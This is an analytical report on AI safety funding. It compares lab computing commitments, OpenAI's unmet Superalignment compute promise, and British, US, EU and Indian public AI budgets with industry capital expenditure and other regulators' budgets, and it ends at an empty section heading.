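Anthropic has also begun arranging its own data centers through partners who provide the land, power and buildings. It will pay $125.2 billion, excluding interest, over a five-year lease. Suppliers may help finance the expansion, with up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. That money would also overlap with the commitments, because it helps pay for the same equipment. Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's example in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit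 on growth.

Large cloud companies have also committed money years ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its capital expenditure forecast for 2026. It had another $152 billion in commitments for leases that had not started and other obligations. Announced sums can shrink before the companies sign a final contract. In August 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI's data center deal with Nvidia was $145 billion smaller than previously reported.

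### What companies disclose about safety

American accounting rules require companies to report research and development costs, but not how much of that spending is for safety. Safety costs also fall under several headings. Research on keeping models under control belongs under research and development, while software that screens customers' requests for dangerous content may be counted as a cost of serving customers. Lawyers and policy staff are normally counted under general expenses.

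Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. This legal form requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI, but sets no minimum for safety spending. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts also include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for donation matching. These charges relate to charitable giving, so they do not measure safety spending.

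Headcounts are the most common substitute for figures on safety spending. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large airliner carries roughly 300 to 400 passengers, so that suggests a few hundred people at most. She described the estimate as rough. It would be considerably higher if it included everyone who trains models to refuse dangerous requests, and lower if it covered only research on losing control of AI.

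Outsiders' counts of staff can also go out of date quickly as people leave or change jobs. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI lost at least eight researchers in a few months of 2024, as well as Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led its main team on controlling future AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, estimated that the number of people there working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He based this on his own knowledge of who did the work, and another insider might have counted different people.

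Even an accurate headcount would leave out computing, which can cost more than salaries. One percent of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $100 million, more than AISI's annual budget. If safety researchers used 1% of the computing, their share would cost about $400 million a year at that rate, as much as 400 researchers at an assumed $1 million each.

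Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how labs allocate their computing, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own measurements, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. Figures on computing are useful for comparing safety budgets only if labs report safety as a separate category and define it the same way.

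### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in July 2023, when it founded its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI more capable than people. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that amount.

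According to these people, OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one person said the shortage had kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company.

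All the sources were anonymous, and some feared losing shares in OpenAI if they spoke openly. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew later relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team got only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

OpenAI's promise was also unclear. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team should get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The promise covered only computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The table shows what each reading would have meant if OpenAI used exactly that amount of computing in the first year and then tripled its use every year.

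| Reading of the promise, as shares of the 2023 amount | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 7% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The year columns give the team's share of all the computing OpenAI would have used in that year. However the promise is read, that share would have been below 1% by the fourth year, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety research became a tiny part of its work.

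The evidence that OpenAI failed to keep the promise is strong, though nobody outside the company can calculate the exact shortfall. A share of 1–2% in the first year would not have broken the promise if OpenAI meant to provide most of the computing at the end. But OpenAI disbanded the team long before then, and there is no public record of it giving the promised amount to similar work elsewhere.

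### Does work that improves the product count as safety?

Companies can reasonably disagree about their safety budgets because the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful. Training with human feedback is the clearest case. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions. In a 2022 OpenAI test, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though it had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

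The same overlap exists in newer work. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files without permission is both a danger and a bad product. Protecting a model from theft keeps it from criminals and protects the company's trade secrets. After the Superalignment team closed, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for "harmony of safety and capabilities", along with rigorous testing and very good security. They wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones.

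Supporters of counting such work argue that it should be judged by its effect on risk, whatever the company's motive. A model that reliably follows instructions can do less accidental harm even if the developer only wanted satisfied customers. Safety staff who work closely with product teams can also fix a problem before release, while a separate research team's paper may go unused. If only spending on separate teams counted, a company that made safety part of every engineer's job would appear to spend nothing on it.

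One argument against counting all this work as safety spending is that companies would pay for most of it even if they had no concern about severe risks, because unreliable products lose customers. Counting it all would also let a lab report a large safety budget by relabeling ordinary product development. Some of the work may increase danger, since a model that follows instructions better is also more useful to a criminal who gets around its safeguards, and a better product brings in money to train stronger models.

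The disagreement depends largely on whether the worst failures of future models will resemble failures that customers notice today. If they do, companies should have commercial reasons to fund much of the necessary research. But if a future model could behave well in every ordinary use and still be dangerous, customers would have no reason to complain, and companies could neglect the problem for years. The Superalignment team worked on problems of this kind and, according to its members, lost the competition for chips.

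Ordinary safety work has commercial value, but that is a poor reason to count its whole cost as safety spending. A fairer method would report dedicated research on severe risks separately from work that serves both safety and commercial purposes. A hypothetical lab spends $10 billion a year on research and development, including $200 million on dedicated safety research and $1 billion on training that makes its models both more helpful and less harmful. Its safety share is 2% if only the dedicated research counts, or 12% if the training counts too. The $200 million should be compared with public spending or philanthropic grants for similar research, and the $1 billion should appear beside it as shared spending.

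Money that labs give to outside researchers is easier to identify, but the known amounts are small. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project is one of the few cases where both the amount and the purpose are public. It equals about 0.02% of OpenAI's costs in 2025. That figure excludes spending on OpenAI's internal safety work, which could be hundreds of times larger.

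## AI safety's share of what governments spend on AI

On current plans, AI safety will receive about 8% to 9% of the main British government funding for AI in the four years to March 2030. The comparable share is about 1% in the EU and well under 1% in the United States and India. Governments decide how to divide their own AI budgets but have little control over private investment in AI, so these shares reflect their priorities more directly than a comparison with private investment does.

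### British plans to 2030

According to yearly research plans from DSIT (2025), AISI's £240 million from the Spending Review covers four years at a flat £60 million a year, down from £66 million in 2025–26. DSIT described the money as funding to maintain AISI's current operations. With inflation at 2%, however, £60 million in the last year would buy only about as much as £57 million in the first.

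Funding for AI research in general will grow quickly over the same period. UKRI plans to spend almost £1.6 billion on AI, its biggest investment area, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The table below uses the yearly figures from UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*.

The last column adds the extra £120 million that AISI received in October 2026, spread over three years from April 2027. The three-year period is a guess based on another item in the same package, £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). Stan lists that item separately from the £10 million a year for studying AI's effects, so the two figures can't be used together to infer a shorter period.

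| Financial year | AISI, original plan | UKRI's AI funding | AISI's share of the two | Share with the extra £120m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | £60m | £244m | 20% | 20% |
| 2027–28 | £60m | £363m | 14% | 22% |
| 2028–29 | £60m | £455m | 12% | 18% |
| 2029–30 | £60m | £524m | 10% | 16% |

Under the original plan, AISI's share would have halved. The new money raises the share for a year, but it then falls again because UKRI's AI funding keeps growing.

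UKRI also funds some safety work. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of its six AI priorities, and UKRI already supports researchers working in government departments on subjects such as AI regulation and safety. It has not published a budget for each priority. If the £1.6 billion were split equally, each would get about £264 million, which is more than AISI's original four-year budget, but most of the "Responsible and trustworthy AI" share would probably be broad safety spending.

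### Adding company support and computing

UKRI's budget leaves out much of what the government spends on AI companies and computers. The Sovereign AI Fund began with £500 million and received another £60 million in October. It buys shares in British AI companies and has also offered grants of $1.3 million to $12 million for datasets and automated laboratories, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026).

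Investing in companies differs from spending on safety tests because the government may get its money back, or make a profit, when it sells its shares. The fund is also starting slowly. DSIT's 2026–27 budget, explained in a memorandum to Parliament (DSIT, 2026), set aside £49.8 million for the fund's financial investments, less than AISI's £60 million.

Public spending on computing is harder to add up because some of the announced sums may overlap. The government is spending £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource. In June 2026, ministers announced a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which includes £750 million for a national AI supercomputer (the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*). They described the £750 million as new, but the supercomputer will be part of the AI Research Resource, so some of its cost may come out of the £1 billion. The government is also paying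 £750 million for a separate supercomputer in Edinburgh, but that one is mainly for scientific modeling, such as climate research, and does not belong in an AI total.

| Planned spending, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Plans in late 2025 | Plans after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £240m | £360m |
| UKRI's AI funding | £1,584m | £1,584m |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500m | £560m |
| Expansion of the AI Research Resource | £1,000m | £1,000m |
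| AI Hardware Plan | None | £350m–£1,100m |
| Procurement, chip academy and local partnerships | None | £108m |
| Total | £3.3bn | £4.0bn–£4.7bn |
| AISI's share | 7% | 8–9% |

The lower figure for the hardware plan assumes that the £1 billion already included the £750 million. Other, smaller overlaps are likely, since UKRI is delivering a £36 million upgrade of the Dawn supercomputer. The table leaves out the £100 million competition that ministers announced in August for companies serving public services, because it is part of Sovereign AI's existing support (the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). It also leaves out the biosecurity and cyber projects in the October package, but including them would lower AISI's share by less than one percentage point.

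### The United States

Stanford HAI has the longest record of public AI spending. Yearly US totals, calculated from its cumulative figures, rose from $4.0 billion in 2022 to $4.9 billion in 2023 and $5.9 billion in 2024. CAISI's budget of at most $10 million was less than 0.2% of the 2024 total. All of NIST's AI work, at $51 million in fiscal 2025, would be about 0.9% of that total, which is closer to safety's share if safety is defined broadly.

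Stanford HAI built the series from federal records of grants, contracts and "other transaction agreements", which are more flexible than ordinary contracts. It counted an award's money only from when AI first appeared in it, so an old computing contract that later added AI would not inflate the earlier years. This makes the series useful for showing growth.

The series is less useful for measuring safety spending because it has no safety category. Anyone looking for safety research would have to read the descriptions of 22,364 grants. It also leaves out civil servants' salaries, so CAISSI's budget and the national total come from different kinds of records.

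The total also includes a lot of research that uses AI as a tool. The health department, which funds medical research, provided 42% of the grant money in 2024. Without its grants, the total falls to about $3.8 billion and CAISSI's share rises to nearly 0.3%. The Department of Defense accounted for another large part, about $600 million of that year's contracts and other agreements, which is 60 times CAISSI's budget.

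The White House's more recent pledge of $5 billion for AI in science is hard to compare with a yearly budget. The money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The pledge is therefore at least partly a change in how agencies use their budgets, and adding it to those budgets would count it twice.

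Kovac does not say over what period the pledged $5 billion would be spent. If agencies spend it in one year, the $27 million requested for CAISSI would equal about 0.5% of it. If they spend it evenly over five years, the same yearly request would equal 2.7% of each year's spending. CAISSI's current limit of $10 million would equal 0.2% in the first case and 1% in the second.

### The EU and India

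The European Commission has said it plans to invest about €1 billion a year in AI through the research program Horizon Europe and through Digital Europe. The EU's narrow safety work gets an estimated €7 million to €10 million a year, or 0.7% to 1% of that amount. Some of the safety money comes from Digital Europe's AI budget, so hiring more people to supervise AI can reduce what is left for promoting it.

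Counting spending on computing would lower the share further. In February 2025, the Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion from public and private sources for AI "gigafactories", or very large data centers. If the EU's own contribution were €500 million a year on top of the €1 billion, the safety share would fall to between 0.5% and 0.7%.

Larger European figures are too broad to use. The law firm Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* cites a €70 billion commitment by the European Investment Bank and a €5 billion fund for growing companies, but both cover technology in general. The bank's commitment also includes loans, which companies have to repay.

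India's data is unusually clear because its cabinet divided the original budget of the IndiaAI Mission by purpose. The cabinet allocated ₹45.6 billion, or 44% of the total, to computing and ₹19.4 billion to financing startups. It allocated only 0.2% to safety, even under a broad definition, so startups were due to get about 95 times as much as safety.

### Did safety gain ground after 2023?

In Britain, safety's share of government spending on AI rose quickly at first, because the government had no comparable testing body before 2023. But in March 2023, a month before it announced the £100 million taskforce, the government had promised about £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and the AI Research Resource. A new government shelved much of this computing money in 2024 and revived the plans a year later.

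Safety funding then grew more slowly than other AI spending. In Stanford HAI's data, the value of new British AI contracts rose from about $290 million in 2023 to $454 million in 2024. Many of these values are contract ceilings rather than actual spending, so the 2026–27 budget is better evidence. In that budget, DSIT cut AISI's funding by £9.0 million (13%) from the previous year's final budget of £69 million. The capital budget of the unit responsible for the AI Research Resource and Sovereign AI rose by £150.3 million, mainly because of those two programs.

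The October package partly reversed this. It gave AISI an extra £120 million, equal to half of its original four-year budget, and the Sovereign AI Fund an extra £60 million, an increase of 12%. But over 2026 as a whole, the June hardware plan added far more for industry and computing than the October package added for AISI. Safety's overall share rose by one or two percentage points at most, and may not have risen at all, because it is unclear how much of the hardware money is new.

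In the United States, CAISSI's budget stayed at about $10 million while federal AI spending grew by about 20% in 2024. If that growth continued, spending would reach $8.4 billion in 2026 and CAISSI's share would be 0.1%. Cuts and delays to science grants make that projection doubtful, but AI safety's share could have risen after 2024 only if total AI spending fell or money for safety increased elsewhere. The EU's safety work has no yearly budget from which to calculate a trend.

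### The case for spending mainly on adoption and capacity

Supporters of this approach start with the possible economic gains. According to Koopman, the Treasury cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. In an economy of about £3 trillion, the lower figure would be worth about £12 billion in the first year, or 200 times AISI's original annual budget. Companies would achieve much of that without public help, but a program that brought a small part of it forward could pay for itself.

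Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, promised "the fastest AI adoption in the G7" and argued against leaving AI to the market alone (UK government, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*). Business leaders have warned that Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign technology companies (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). AISI's loss of early access to American models in September 2026 lends some support to this warning.

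But £560 million is unlikely to make Britain independent in the most advanced models, when Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. The money could make more difference in narrower fields such as chip design. The government calculates that 5% of a future trillion-dollar AI chip market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue, though that share is an ambition rather than a forecast of what the hardware plan will achieve.

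Safety's share may also be low because testing models costs less than providing public computing capacity. A team of a hundred people can test a model that millions will use, while computing capacity has to grow with the number of researchers who need it. A government could fund every useful safety test and still spend many times as much on computers. HM Treasury adds that businesses will adopt AI, and investors will back it, more readily if the country is protected against cyber and biological threats, which would make some safety spending part of the plan for growth.

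### The case for safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good if many people can benefit from it at once and the provider cannot exclude those who haven't paid. Much safety research fits this description. If AISI finds a way to stop AI models from helping someone make a biological weapon, and companies adopt it, everyone is safer. A company that paid for the same research would receive only a small part of the benefit, and its rivals could copy the published method. The company would also suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. Companies therefore have reason to spend less on such research than would be best for the public.

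Startups and data centers have other sources of money. Two British chip companies, Fractile and Olix, have together raised more than £320 million, over five times the extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. If private investors would have backed the fund's companies anyway, the public money adds little except a government stake. The extra £60 million would fund AISI for a year at its original budget.

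Supporters of adoption can answer that basic AI research is also a public good, and that university researchers can rarely afford the computers it requires. The public-good argument is therefore a stronger objection to buying shares in companies than to funding UKRI's grants or the AI Research Resource. Some safety work also doesn't need public money, because customers will pay for models that make fewer mistakes.

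The argument also does not establish how much a government should spend, which depends on what more money would achieve if specialists are hard to hire. A better test than equal shares would be whether AISI has to turn down useful work for lack of money while the Sovereign AI Fund backs companies that could have found private investors.

Governments, like companies, can underfund safety because they can benefit from work that others pay for. British tests, for example, can also protect Americans, Europeans and Indians. Their governments spend a much smaller share of their AI money on safety than Britain does. They may be relying on others to do the work, but it is equally possible that they consider the risks less urgent.

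## How the sums compare

In 2023, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft put about $2,500 into capital expenditure for every dollar that governments budgeted for narrow AI safety work. By 2026 the figure had risen to about $5,200, even though the public budgets had more than doubled. Over the same three years, the companies' capital expenditure per dollar of philanthropic safety funding fell from about $1,900 to about $520.

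### The combined table

In 2023 the UK taskforce had the only large public budget for narrow safety work. Half of its £100 million is $62 million, at about $1.24 to the pound. Adding about $41 million for NIST's other AI work and about $6 million for the government's share of NSF's first safety grants gives a broad total of about $110 million. Of philanthropy's $80 million, $46 million came from Open Philanthropy, about $28 million from SFF and $5–6 million from the LTFF.

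Public funding for AI safety in 2026 comes to about $140 million. This is the sum of about $80 million for AISI (£60 million at October's exchange rate), up to $10 million for the American center, about $20 million for the Canadian, Singaporean and Australian institutes together, about $10 million for the EU's safety work, and about $20 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI program. Adding $45 million for NIST's other AI work brings the broad total to $185 million. The philanthropy figure is the midpoint of $0.9–1.85 billion, and the capital expenditure figure is the midpoint of $720–740 billion.

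| Annual sum | 2023 | 2026 | Growth | Capital expenditure per dollar, 2023 | Capital expenditure per dollar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money, narrow safety | $62m | $140m | 2.3 times | $2,500 | $5,200 |
| Public money, broad safety | $110m | $185m | 1.7 times | $1,400 | $3,900 |
| Philanthropic commitments | $80m | $1.4bn | 17 times | $1,900 | $520 |
| Narrow public money and philanthropy | $142m | $1.5bn | 11 times | $1,100 | $470 |
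| Capital expenditure of the four companies | $154bn | $730bn | 4.7 times | | |

Spreading Coefficient's grants over two and a half years lowers the philanthropic forecast for 2026 to about $940 million, and the companies will spend about $780 for each philanthropic dollar. Outside funding for AI safety has still grown faster than investment in AI since 2023, because of philanthropists rather than governments.

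The four companies' capital expenditure of $730 billion a year comes to about $83 million an hour. AISI's annual budget equals 58 minutes of that spending, and the American center's $10 million equals about seven minutes. In 2023, when the companies spent less than $18 million an hour, the taskforce's budget equaled three and a half hours. Olson wrote that companies' investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error". The phrase also fits public budgets, because the $20 billion gap between the low and high forecasts of capital expenditure is about 140 times what governments budget for narrow safety.

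### Which choices move the ratio

The central case divides the four companies' whole capital expenditure by narrow public budgets. This counts some warehouses and ordinary servers as AI but leaves out other companies that build AI data centers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and may spend $88 billion, for a total of up to $828 billion. Some of SpaceX's spending will pay for rockets and satellites. Adding Oracle's forecast of about $50 billion brings the highest total to nearly $880 billion.

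| Case | Private investment | Public safety money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $430bn (60% of the lower forecast) | $245m (broad definition, highest estimate) | 1,800 to 1 |
| Central | $730bn | $140m (narrow definition) | 5,200 to 1 |
| High | $880bn (with SpaceX and Oracle) | $130m (narrow definition, lowest estimate) | 6,800 to 1 |

The highest estimates of public money assume that AISI receives an early share of October's £120 million in 2026–27. Changing one input at a time shows how much each choice matters:

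| Change to the central case | Ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 5,200 to 1 |
| Add SpaceX and Oracle | 6,300 to 1 |
| Use the broad definition of safety | 3,900 to 1 |
| Use the highest estimate of narrow public money | 3,700 to 1 |
| Count only 60% of capital expenditure as AI | 3,100 to 1 |
| Add philanthropy to the public money | 470 to 1 |

The ratio between safety funding and AI investment depends far more on whether philanthropy is included than on anything else. For public money alone, the largest uncertainty is how much of the companies' spending is for AI, which Epoch AI could not get from their filings either. The definition of safety changed the total for the UK's October package fourfold, but it changes this ratio by only about a quarter, mainly because few governments publish budgets for reliability or fairness work.

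Accounting methods matter much less than the choices above, changing the total by about a tenth. For 2025, the data visualization site Voronoi gives $448 billion for the four companies and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the same five companies at nearly half a trillion dollars, by adding together cash purchases and new finance leases from their filings.

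### Growth and levels

Public budgets for AI safety kept pace with investment in AI for two years, then fell behind over the following year. The table uses midpoints where the estimates are ranges.

| Year | Narrow public money | Capital expenditure | Capital expenditure per public dollar | Capital expenditure per philanthropic dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $62m | $154bn | $2,500 | $1,900 |
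| 2024 | $110m | $250bn | $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2025 | $155m | $413bn | $2,700 | $880 |
| 2026 | $140m | $730bn | $5,200 | $520 |

Capital expenditure rose by 77% between 2025 and 2026. Public money fell slightly, because AISI's basic budget dropped from £66 million to £60 million and the Alignment Project had no second round. Governments would have needed to budget about $290 million in 2026, roughly twice what they did, to keep the ratio of public money to capital expenditure at its 2023 level.

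The choice of starting year affects this comparison. Public money was close to zero in 2022, before the first institute, so growth measured from that year would be extremely large. The industry's capital expenditure hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, and that was the only year in which public money clearly grew faster.

The extra money for AISI will probably not restore the old ratio. Spread over three years, £120 million adds about $53 million a year and would bring narrow public money to about $193 million in 2027. If the four companies spend $1 trillion that year, as Fitzgerald expects, the ratio will again be about 5,200 to 1. If Congress also granted the American center's requested increase, the ratio would fall slightly, to about 4,800 to 1.

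Capital expenditure may not keep growing this fast, however. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by 72% a year from mid-2023 through 2025, while the cash that the companies' businesses generate has grown by about 23% a year. Ghosts in the Machine's *Big Tech Spent $557BN. It Made $543BN* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of the four companies and Oracle, whose capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded the cash from their operations for the first time in records going back to 2011. They can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference, but investors are already nervous.

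A crash in AI investment would make the ratio look better without any additional safety testing. If capital expenditure fell back to its 2024 level of $250 billion and public budgets stayed the same, the ratio would be 1,800 to 1, lower than in 2023.

### Where the popular ratios come from

Campaigners and commentators have quoted ratios from 100 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1. The ratios differ mostly because people count different things, so they do not form a trend.

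The reference page *Safety Research & Resources* estimates the ratio of AI capability spending to safety spending at 10,000 to 1 "or worse", and puts capability investment at more than $100 billion a year. At $100 billion, that ratio would leave $10 million for safety. Two other figures on the page suggest that safety spending is higher. The page counts about 1,100 full-time safety researchers, and $10 million would be only about $9,000 for each. It also puts safety funding at 0.0004% of world GDP, which is about $440 million in a world economy of about $110 trillion. That would make the ratio about 230 to 1.

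The original source of the 10,000 to 1 ratio is unclear. Someone may have divided worldwide company investment by the American center's yearly budget of $10 million. The ratio is too high by more than a factor of ten for all safety spending. Even for public money alone, it is above the high case for 2026.

A ratio of 2,000 to 1 in circulation is attributed to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast, reports that the technology critic Tristan Harris credited Russell with it, but does not give the figures behind it. The ratio is close to that of AI capital expenditure to public money for AI safety in 2023 through 2025, but including philanthropy with the public money lowers the 2025 ratio to about 660 to 1.

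The ratio of 1,000 to 1 has the clearest inputs. *About me and Manifund*, by akrolsmir, compares $100–500 billion of spending on frontier AI in 2025 with roughly $100–500 million on safety. Pairing opposite ends of those ranges gives ratios from 200 to 1 to 5,000 to 1, so 1,000 to 1 is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, though a fair one for 2025. Akrolsmir also predicted that safety spending would grow faster than AI spending, and philanthropy has done so in 2026. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a petition for more alignment funding, uses the same ratio.

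*Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend*, an FAQ answer about the field, gives an older ratio of 100 to 1. It compares funding for AI research with funding for AI safety research and leaves out data centers, so setting it beside a later figure of 1,000 to 1 would wrongly suggest that safety lost nine-tenths of its share. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range of 200 to 1,200 to 1, with the caveat that it "depends on how you count". The combined ratios for 2023 through 2026 all fall within that range.

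### Is the ratio the right measure?

Some people think the ratio means little because testing a model costs far less than building one. Suppose developers release ten major models in a year, each costing $5 billion to build, and an institute spends $5 million testing each one. The ratio is 1,000 to 1. If the next ten models cost $10 billion each, the ratio doubles, but the institute can still test them all for $50 million.

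Their opponents reply that testing also gets more expensive as the industry grows. If specialists' pay and the price of computing double along with the cost of the models, the same $50 million pays for only half as much testing. Some of this is already happening, since institutes compete with AI companies for specialists, and the American center now has agreements with five developers instead of two on much the same budget.

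Both arguments are partly right, because they are about different costs. Testers' salaries and the number of models rise with the industry, but not in proportion to spending on land, buildings and power. If capital expenditure doubled, an institute might need to grow by a fifth or by half, and no published figures show which. For testing, a more useful measure would be the share of major new models an institute examined before release, and how long it spent examining them.

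Whether the ratio matters also depends on what the money is meant to do. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) described government institutes as a kind of gatekeeper, whose job is not to produce safe AI. He also wanted companies to build provably safe systems "on a scale comparable to the unsafe AI companies". A gatekeeper can be small, but developing a rival way of building AI would take money in proportion to the industry's, and $140 million would be too little for a serious attempt.

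Research on controlling advanced models falls between these two. It often needs a lot of computing, though less than building the models, and the best comparison is with what labs spend on their own research. Anthropic's computing costs, excluding those of serving customers, were at least $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026, or $13 billion at a yearly rate. In the central case, all public money for AI safety, narrowly defined, equals about 1% of that.

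Timing matters for this kind of research as well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These results depend heavily on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk. But the model illustrates why two labs that gave safety research the same share of their computing over several years could face very different risks if one of them used most of that share too late.

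The effect of extra computing for safety research also depends on where it comes from. In Gan's model, taking it from capability research delays more powerful systems and gives safety researchers longer to prepare, but taking it from customers does not. A ratio of capability to safety spending does not measure how much time the researchers have.

The economist Charles I. Jones's paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* bases its estimate on the value of a life rather than on ratios to investment. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, that is $5,000 per person a year, and spending about 5% of GDP annually could be justified. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post about the paper, puts the range for the United States at $290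 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The upper figure is about twice the four companies' capital expenditure.

The calculation depends heavily on the size of the risk, since a risk of 0.01% would justify only a hundredth as much spending. It also depends on whether spending reduces the risk. Nobody knows how to turn $290 billion a year into safer AI, and the field would struggle to hire enough people to spend even a small part of it. Jones compares the sum with the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly through reduced economic activity. A country could likewise give up much of the sum for AI safety by accepting slower AI development, and that lost income would not appear in any institute's budget.

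### Comparison with other regulators

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and medicines also examine things that cost far more to build than to check. The table below gives rounded US figures for about 2023. It covers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, but only the human drugs program of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the aviation safety office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

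| Regulator | Annual budget | Who pays | Industry spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | $0.93bn | Mostly the industry, through fees | $25bn to generate nuclear power | About 27 to 1 |
| FDA, human drugs | $2.2bn | About two-thirds from drug companies' fees | $100bn on research by large drug companies | About 45 to 1 |
| FAA, aviation safety | $1.6bn | Mostly taxes on tickets and fuel | Over $200bn in airline operating costs | Over 125 to 1 |

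Even at the aviation ratio, $730 billion of investment would mean about $5.8 billion of public oversight, over 40 times the narrow total. If only 60% of the investment counts as AI, the oversight would still be 25 times the narrow total. The low cost of checking compared with building cannot explain a gap this large, because the NRC also only checks reactors and doesn't build them.

Other differences explain some of the gap. These agencies license products, inspect thousands of sites and enforce the law, while most AI safety institutes only test and research. The industries they regulate are mature, so most of their spending is on running what they already have. Comparing a regulator's budget with one year's capital expenditure in a construction boom makes the regulator look smaller. OpenAI's total costs in 2025, $34 billion, are more comparable to what those industries spend. At the drug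 regulator's ratio, those costs would correspond to a budget of about $750 million, nearly five times what all the governments in the table budgeted for narrow safety that year.

The regulators' budgets also leave out most of the cost of proving that a product is safe. Drug companies pay for clinical trials, and FDA staff review the results. Russell wants AI developers likewise to prove in advance that a system will not do certain things, such as break into other computers. If they had to, a small public budget would be less worrying.

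The histories of these agencies partly support both sides of the argument over testing costs. The NRC grew in the late 2000s, when companies applied to build new reactors, and shrank after many of the projects collapsed. The FDA's drug fees rise with its workload. Both budgets follow the number and difficulty of applications more closely than the industry's total spending. That supports the view that a regulator need not match investment dollar for dollar, but also that its budget should grow when there is more to examine.

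Fees make that growth easier, because a regulator doesn't have to compete with hospitals and schools for each increase. They can also make an agency too eager to please the companies that fund it, though a company can't withdraw a fee required by law as it can voluntary access to a model. Taxpayers fund nearly all the narrow public work on AI safety. A levy of two cents on every $100 of the four companies' capital expenditure would raise about $146 million a year, enough to double spending on that work.

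## What the public money paid for

By late 2026, AISI could simulate a well-defended company network, let an unreleased AI model attack it, and publish the results within three weeks. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had almost stopped publishing them.

### Five tests of a material change

Even a program that exists mainly for show can employ good people and produce reports. Five tests help to tell a material change from a symbolic one:

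| Test | What counts as evidence | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | The government can do something it could not do in 2022 | A new body or a new name |
| Additionality | Work that nobody would have done without the money | Work that private evaluators were already doing |
| Survival | Staff, budget and freedom to publish outlast the founding government | The body's legal existence |
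| Influence on other spending | Other funders or departments pay for something because of the institute's work | Spending that rose for other reasons |
| Effect on companies | A developer delays a release, fixes a flaw or spends more on safety because of a public test | A statement welcoming the test |

An institute's new capability is the easiest to check, because its publications show it. Judging additionality means guessing what would have happened without the money. Companies mostly decide on releases and safeguards in private, so a lack of evidence that public testing influenced those decisions is only weak evidence that it didn't.

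### AISI's hardest test

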